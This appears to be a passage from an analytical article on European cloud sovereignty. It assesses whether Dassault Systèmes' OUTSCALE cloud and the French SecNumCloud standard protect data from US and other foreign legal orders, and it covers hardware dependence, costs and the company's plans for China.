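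In November 2025, while Charlès was still executive chairman, Dassault Systèmes and 11 other companies announced the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance (ESTIA), with a formal launch planned for 2026. The founders include Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud and Orange. According to Dassault Systèmes, they want a clear legal definition of a sovereign cloud and for public bodies to act as an "anchor customer" for sensitive data. Agreeing on the definition could be awkward, because Orange owns half of Bleu and would presumably want licensed clouds to count.

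The size of the market explains the demand for public contracts. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, told the French deputies that European public bodies spend roughly €10 billion a year with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He welcomed a recent European Commission cloud tender for European suppliers, but it was worth only €180 million.

The Commission gave the French side part of what it wanted in June 2026, when it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act would create four levels of sovereignty for clouds sold to the public sector, with independent audits and a supervising authority in each country. Julie Latawiec of Cloud Temple, a French provider with SecNumCloud qualification, said the proposal was clearly inspired by French policy, but Le Monde Informatique found no real preference for European suppliers in it. The framework covers only public buyers, so a private manufacturer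 could still put its designs on any cloud. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, some of which opposed the sovereignty criteria in EUCS, must approve the text before it becomes law.

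## Does OUTSCALE put data beyond the reach of non-European law, and what do critics say?

OUTSCALE makes it much harder for a US court to obtain a customer's files, but it probably can't prevent it entirely, because its owner does a lot of business in the United States.

OUTSCALE started in France in 2010, with Dassault Systèmes as an early investor. When Dassault Systèmes bought a majority in 2017, OUTSCALE had ten data centres across Europe, North America and Asia. It had written its own software for running a cloud, TINA OS, according to Digitalisation World's *Dassault Systèmes acquires stake in Outscale*. Pascal Daloz, who later succeeded Charlès, was already praising OUTSCALE's "data sovereignty compliance approach". OUTSCALE now runs the group's cloud and AI platform for all its customers, and also sells to public bodies, health care and finance.

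Its newer products are mostly for AI. In November 2025 it began offering the French company Mistral AI's assistant, Le Chat Enterprise, and AI Studio, a set of tools for building AI applications (Dassault Systèmes, *A New Era of Sovereign AI*, 2025). In June 2026 it gave outside customers access to its "AI Factories", computing centres for training and running AI models. Dassault Systèmes had built them for its own software, using technology from the American chip company Nvidia (Dassault Systèmes, *OUTSCALE EXPERIENCES 2026*, 2026).

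OUTSCALE is far smaller than the hyperscalers. It is one of thirteen brands of Dassault Systèmes, whose total revenue was just over €6 billion in 2025. Damien Lucas, who runs the French provider Scaleway, told the Assemblée nationale that Europeans spend at least €80 billion a year on public cloud services. Even OVHcloud, with revenue of €1.2 billion, can invest only about €350 million a year.

### What SecNumCloud 3.2 requires

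On 11 December 2023 OUTSCALE became the first provider to qualify under version 3.2 of SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard. The agency sets out the conditions in *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022):

- **Ownership.** The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and together such companies may not hold more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. If the shares are listed, only holders with stakes large enough to require a declaration count.
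- **Location.** The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and run the service from there. Support staff may work from elsewhere under supervision.
- **Staff access.** If support staff need to see a customer's data to fix a problem, the customer must explicitly consent. The provider must vet the person, log what they do and withdraw access afterwards. If the person is outside the EU, a vetted supervisor must watch in real time and be able to block any action.
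- **Outside suppliers.** A non-European supplier must have no technical means of obtaining the data. The provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

The provider must encrypt stored data, generally with at least one key per customer, but ANSSI does not require the customer to hold the keys. The encryption is meant to stop someone from recovering data from a discarded disk or reused storage, but it doesn't prevent the provider from reading the data.

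Dassault Systèmes' *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2* (2023) describes the result of qualification as "immunity to extraterritorial laws". ANSSI uses the weaker term "protection", and requires providers to give customers, on request, information for assessing the risk that non-European law applies to their data. This requirement would be unnecessary if qualification eliminated the risk.

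### One order, three clouds

Suppose US prosecutors investigating a bribery case obtain a warrant for an aircraft part's design file, which a French manufacturer stores on a rented cloud in Paris.

If the cloud belongs to an American provider, US authorities serve the warrant on its US parent. If the provider's legal challenges fail, it must hand over a readable file if it holds the encryption keys. When only the manufacturer holds them, the provider can supply only an encrypted file. Confidential computing may extend that protection to files in use.

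On a licensed cloud that meets SecNumCloud's conditions, the American company supplies the software but cannot reach customers' data, so a warrant served on it should produce none. The French operator holds the encryption keys unless the customer does. Prosecutors would need a US court to have jurisdiction over that operator or over a shareholder able to make it produce the data. They might also consider using the software itself to reach the data. Jean Coumaros, the head of Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology, told Capgemini that SecNumCloud requires his company to monitor and audit all traffic between Microsoft and its cloud. These checks make hidden access through the software harder, but customers have to trust the audits.

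No American cloud company is involved in OUTSCALE, so prosecutors would have to serve a demand for data on OUTSCALE or Dassault Systèmes. OUTSCALE holds the encryption keys unless customers encrypt their files themselves.

In all three cases, the prosecutors can still ask the French authorities to collect the file under a mutual legal assistance treaty. They can also request it from the manufacturer itself, which the US Department of Justice recommends where practical. An aircraft manufacturer that sells in the United States may well be under the jurisdiction of US courts, even if it keeps its data in a French cloud. A sovereign cloud can, however, prevent a foreign government from obtaining the file from the provider without the manufacturer's knowledge.

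### Does Dassault Systèmes's American business expose OUTSCALE?

OUTSCALE's chief executive, Philippe Miltin, told the Assemblée nationale under oath that the company's ownership and organisation place it outside the scope of extraterritorial laws. He said that OUTSCALE is a French entity owned by a French listed company, and that its teams, processes and support are in France and elsewhere in Europe.

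European ownership does not rule out US jurisdiction. Dassault Systèmes owns SolidWorks and Medidata, both American companies when it bought them.

An order could go to one of these subsidiaries, but it would cover data held in France only if the subsidiary controlled it. SecNumCloud largely prevents this. OUTSCALE must run the qualified service from the EU, and any company based outside the EU that helps to provide it must be technically unable to obtain the data. If OUTSCALE follows these rules, an engineer at SolidWorks could not produce the file even if ordered to.

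An order to the French parent is harder to dismiss. Dassault Systèmes has deliberately sought American business for decades, which counts in favour of jurisdiction. A court that found jurisdiction would then ask whether the parent could produce OUTSCALE's data. That would depend on the facts, but Dassault Systèmes might struggle to deny control over a brand that runs its own platform. It could still argue that French law forbids disclosure and that prosecutors should use the treaty. The company is therefore in a much better position than Microsoft, but "immunity" overstates its protection.

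OUTSCALE's competitors take a stricter view. Lucas told the deputies that Scaleway has no shareholders, subsidiaries or staff outside Europe, because foreign laws keep changing. Coumaros refuses to serve companies outside the EU because entering the US market could bring Bleu under the laws it is meant to avoid. Both men are promoting rival services, but their policy also loses them customers, which suggests they take the risk seriously. NumSpot, the joint venture that Dassault Systèmes co-founded, has no organisation outside Europe either, but it currently builds its platform on OUTSCALE's infrastructure and so may share some of OUTSCALE's exposure to non-European law.

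Buying Dassault Systèmes's software also doesn't guarantee that a design will be stored on the qualified cloud. ANSSI qualifies particular services, not whole companies, and a data centre in North America or Asia can't meet the requirement to keep data in the EU. A manufacturer should check which service its contract covers, where that service runs and whether the contract includes the qualification certificate. It should also ask OUTSCALE for its information on the risk from non-European law, and ask specifically about orders addressed to the parent company.

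### American technology inside a French cloud

"At OUTSCALE, we have no technological dependency on the United States," Miltin said in an interview quoted in OUTSCALE's post *European Digital Sovereignty*, written the day after a November 2025 summit in Berlin.

Taken literally, this is false. In February 2026 Dassault Systèmes said that OUTSCALE's AI factories would use Nvidia's latest infrastructure on three continents. They also use Nvidia's open models and software libraries, so the dependence extends to software as well as chips. ActuIA's old company profile, *3DS OUTSCALE*, lists Cisco, NetApp, Intel and Nvidia as sources of OUTSCALE's cloud technology. Miltin himself told the deputies in April 2026 that OUTSCALE can buy its infrastructure from two sources, in Europe, the United States or Asia.

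Avoiding non-European hardware would be hard. Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Cour des comptes, France's state audit office, testified that semiconductors, network equipment and computers come mostly from the United States and Asia, and that Europe has no sovereignty in hardware (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2026). Dominique Luzeaux, a French general working on NATO's digital transformation, named Cisco, Juniper and Huawei as the main suppliers of routers. He said the software in modern routers can be controlled remotely, which makes them a key dependency (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2026).

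The narrower claim that OUTSCALE does not rely on an American licensor for its core cloud software is easier to defend. Miltin told the deputies that OUTSCALE develops its own orchestrator, which allocates computing and storage to customers, and its own hypervisor, which lets several customers share a machine safely. It builds TINA OS from open-source components. Many cloud providers license this kind of software from the American company VMware. After Broadcom bought VMware, some customers' licence prices rose as much as sevenfold, according to Marcovitch. A provider with its own software avoids the risk of such increases, and no American licensor can withdraw its permission to operate.

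OUTSCALE also depends on the United States for chips. If the United States banned further exports, OUTSCALE's existing servers would keep running, but it could not easily replace them or add more. The dependence is greatest in AI, the part of its business that OUTSCALE is promoting most heavily. AI customers want the newest processors, and AMD, an obvious alternative to Nvidia, is also American.

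### Higher costs and fewer services

The Cour des comptes found that government bodies using commercial SecNumCloud services paid 25% to 45% more than for traditional hosting, not counting the cost of moving existing applications. Marcovitch said these clouds also offered a narrower range of services than the American hyperscalers.

French providers dispute both criticisms. Lucas, speaking as a seller, said Scaleway covers 90% of uses and is almost 40% cheaper than the hyperscalers on average. He compared Scaleway with American clouds, while the auditors compared qualified clouds with traditional hosting, so both figures could be right. Lucas estimated that AWS has about 600 ready-made services, and NumSpot's Éric Haddad said customers use very few of such a long list. That may be true of any one customer, but different customers need different services.

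OUTSCALE's range of services is still incomplete. It launched managed databases, which the provider maintains for the customer, only in June 2026. It already sells managed Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, but has so far only committed to getting that service qualified under SecNumCloud. The first managed database is NuoDB, which belongs to Dassault Systèmes. Customers that build applications around features specific to NuoDB may find it hard to leave, which would be the same kind of dependence that Miltin warns about with American suppliers.

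Miltin also said that OUTSCALE differed fundamentally from the hyperscalers because it charged no exit fees, but AWS and Google say they no longer charge them either.

On the other hand, today's price is a poor guide to the cost over ten years. Henri d'Agrain heads the staff of Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services. He testified that business software and cloud prices were rising by about 9% a year, when 2.7% would be normal, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). The estimate comes from a Cigref-commissioned study of 54 European companies. Cigref's members would like lower prices, so they have a reason to stress the increases. But if its prices kept rising at 9% a year, a supplier that started 30% cheaper than a rival could lose its advantage within about six years, assuming the rival's prices rose at the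 normal rate.

The auditors recommended that public bodies settle for the performance they need, and did not advise choosing a cloud on price or capability alone. They examined the Health Data Hub, which chose Microsoft and had a working service within months. In their view, that choice then held back the platform's development, and a less capable sovereign service would probably have had a smoother start and wider use.

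### Is SecNumCloud protectionist?

An American provider can't meet SecNumCloud's ownership limits, however good its security is. In its *Comments to ANSSI on SecNumCloud (Version 3.2.a)* (2021), the software industry lobby BSA welcomed ANSSI's use of international security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. These standards cover how a provider manages security, so companies from any country can meet them.

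The defence of ANSSI's limits on who may own a provider is that ownership affects whose courts can give the company orders. But if legal exposure is the concern, it is odd that ANSSI sets no similar limit on the foreign businesses that the provider or its parent may own, since a large American business can be a greater legal risk than a small American stake. Scaleway's rule fits the stated purpose better, though OUTSCALE would fail it.

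Other parts of SecNumCloud don't look protectionist. ANSSI qualified S3NS, which runs Google's technology. A rule designed to keep American products out probably wouldn't allow that. Google can still earn licence fees in France, but it can't operate the service itself.

Miltin wants more than a neutral security rule. He called for an open preference for home technology, especially for sensitive uses, and said other large economies support their own champions directly. Octave Klaba of OVHcloud made a similar point about US government contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, which he said had helped the hyperscalers develop their services. These arguments for industrial policy may be good ones, but they should be judged by their effect on European industry and their cost to customers. Fear of the CLOUD Act doesn't justify favouring a French supplier for data that nobody needs to keep secret.

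### Is full independence the right goal?

Coumaros says "digital autarky does not exist" and even the most sovereign European clouds use American or Asian components. He wants customers to keep their dependence at an acceptable level. This view suits Bleu, which depends on Microsoft, and Capgemini, which owns half of Bleu and published the interview.

People without that interest agree with him on the main point. Luzeaux told the deputies that no country is sovereign over a whole supply chain. He would sort dependencies into critical, sensitive and negotiable ones, and aim for reversibility, the ability to get out of a dependence when necessary. He expected rebuilding a degree of independence in the critical areas to take five to ten years.

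D'Agrain said that sovereignty belongs only to states and that talk of a "sovereign cloud" is often intellectual laziness. In his view, companies should start from their own risks and work on resilience, their ability to withstand shocks. He also said most large organisations now have strategies for keeping their most sensitive data on their own infrastructure while using international providers for other work. This is a serious alternative to OUTSCALE's public cloud, though OUTSCALE can still compete for some of this business, as it did with the defence cloud on Dassault Aviation's premises.

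Miltin's advice to reserve sovereign clouds for sensitive work is close to this view, despite his claim about having no American dependency. The practical disagreement is over which dependencies a manufacturer can accept. Bleu's customers get familiar tools but continue to depend on Microsoft's software. OUTSCALE's customers avoid that dependence, but they still need foreign hardware and get fewer services.

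### Commercial interest and the plan for China

If manufacturers became more worried about American clouds, Charlès's company could sell them both the design software and the cloud to run it on. The Cour des comptes shares the concern about legal risk and has no such commercial interest. Still, the company's interest is a good reason not to rely on its own account of how well OUTSCALE solves the problem.

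The company's plans since Charlès stepped down as chairman show how flexible the word "sovereign" can be. In October 2026, La Lettre's *Dassault Systèmes secretly readies to enter China's industrial AI market* reported that the company would launch its first Asian AI Factory from Shanghai in 2027. It hopes OUTSCALE and its partnership with Nvidia will win over Chinese manufacturers worried about industrial espionage.

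For those customers, OUTSCALE would be a foreign cloud. A Chinese manufacturer might reasonably prefer a French supplier to an American one, but by the logic used in Europe it should prefer a Chinese one. The factory would presumably also be subject to Chinese law. D'Agrain compared China's 2017 intelligence law to Section 702, and Miltin listed China among the countries with extraterritorial laws. Nvidia's involvement also creates a dependence on the US government, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

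A separate Chinese operation would give the group more to lose if Beijing demanded its cooperation, just as its American business does with Washington. It would not by itself expose a design file stored in Paris, but European customers would have good reason to ask for proof that staff and systems in Shanghai can't reach the French cloud.
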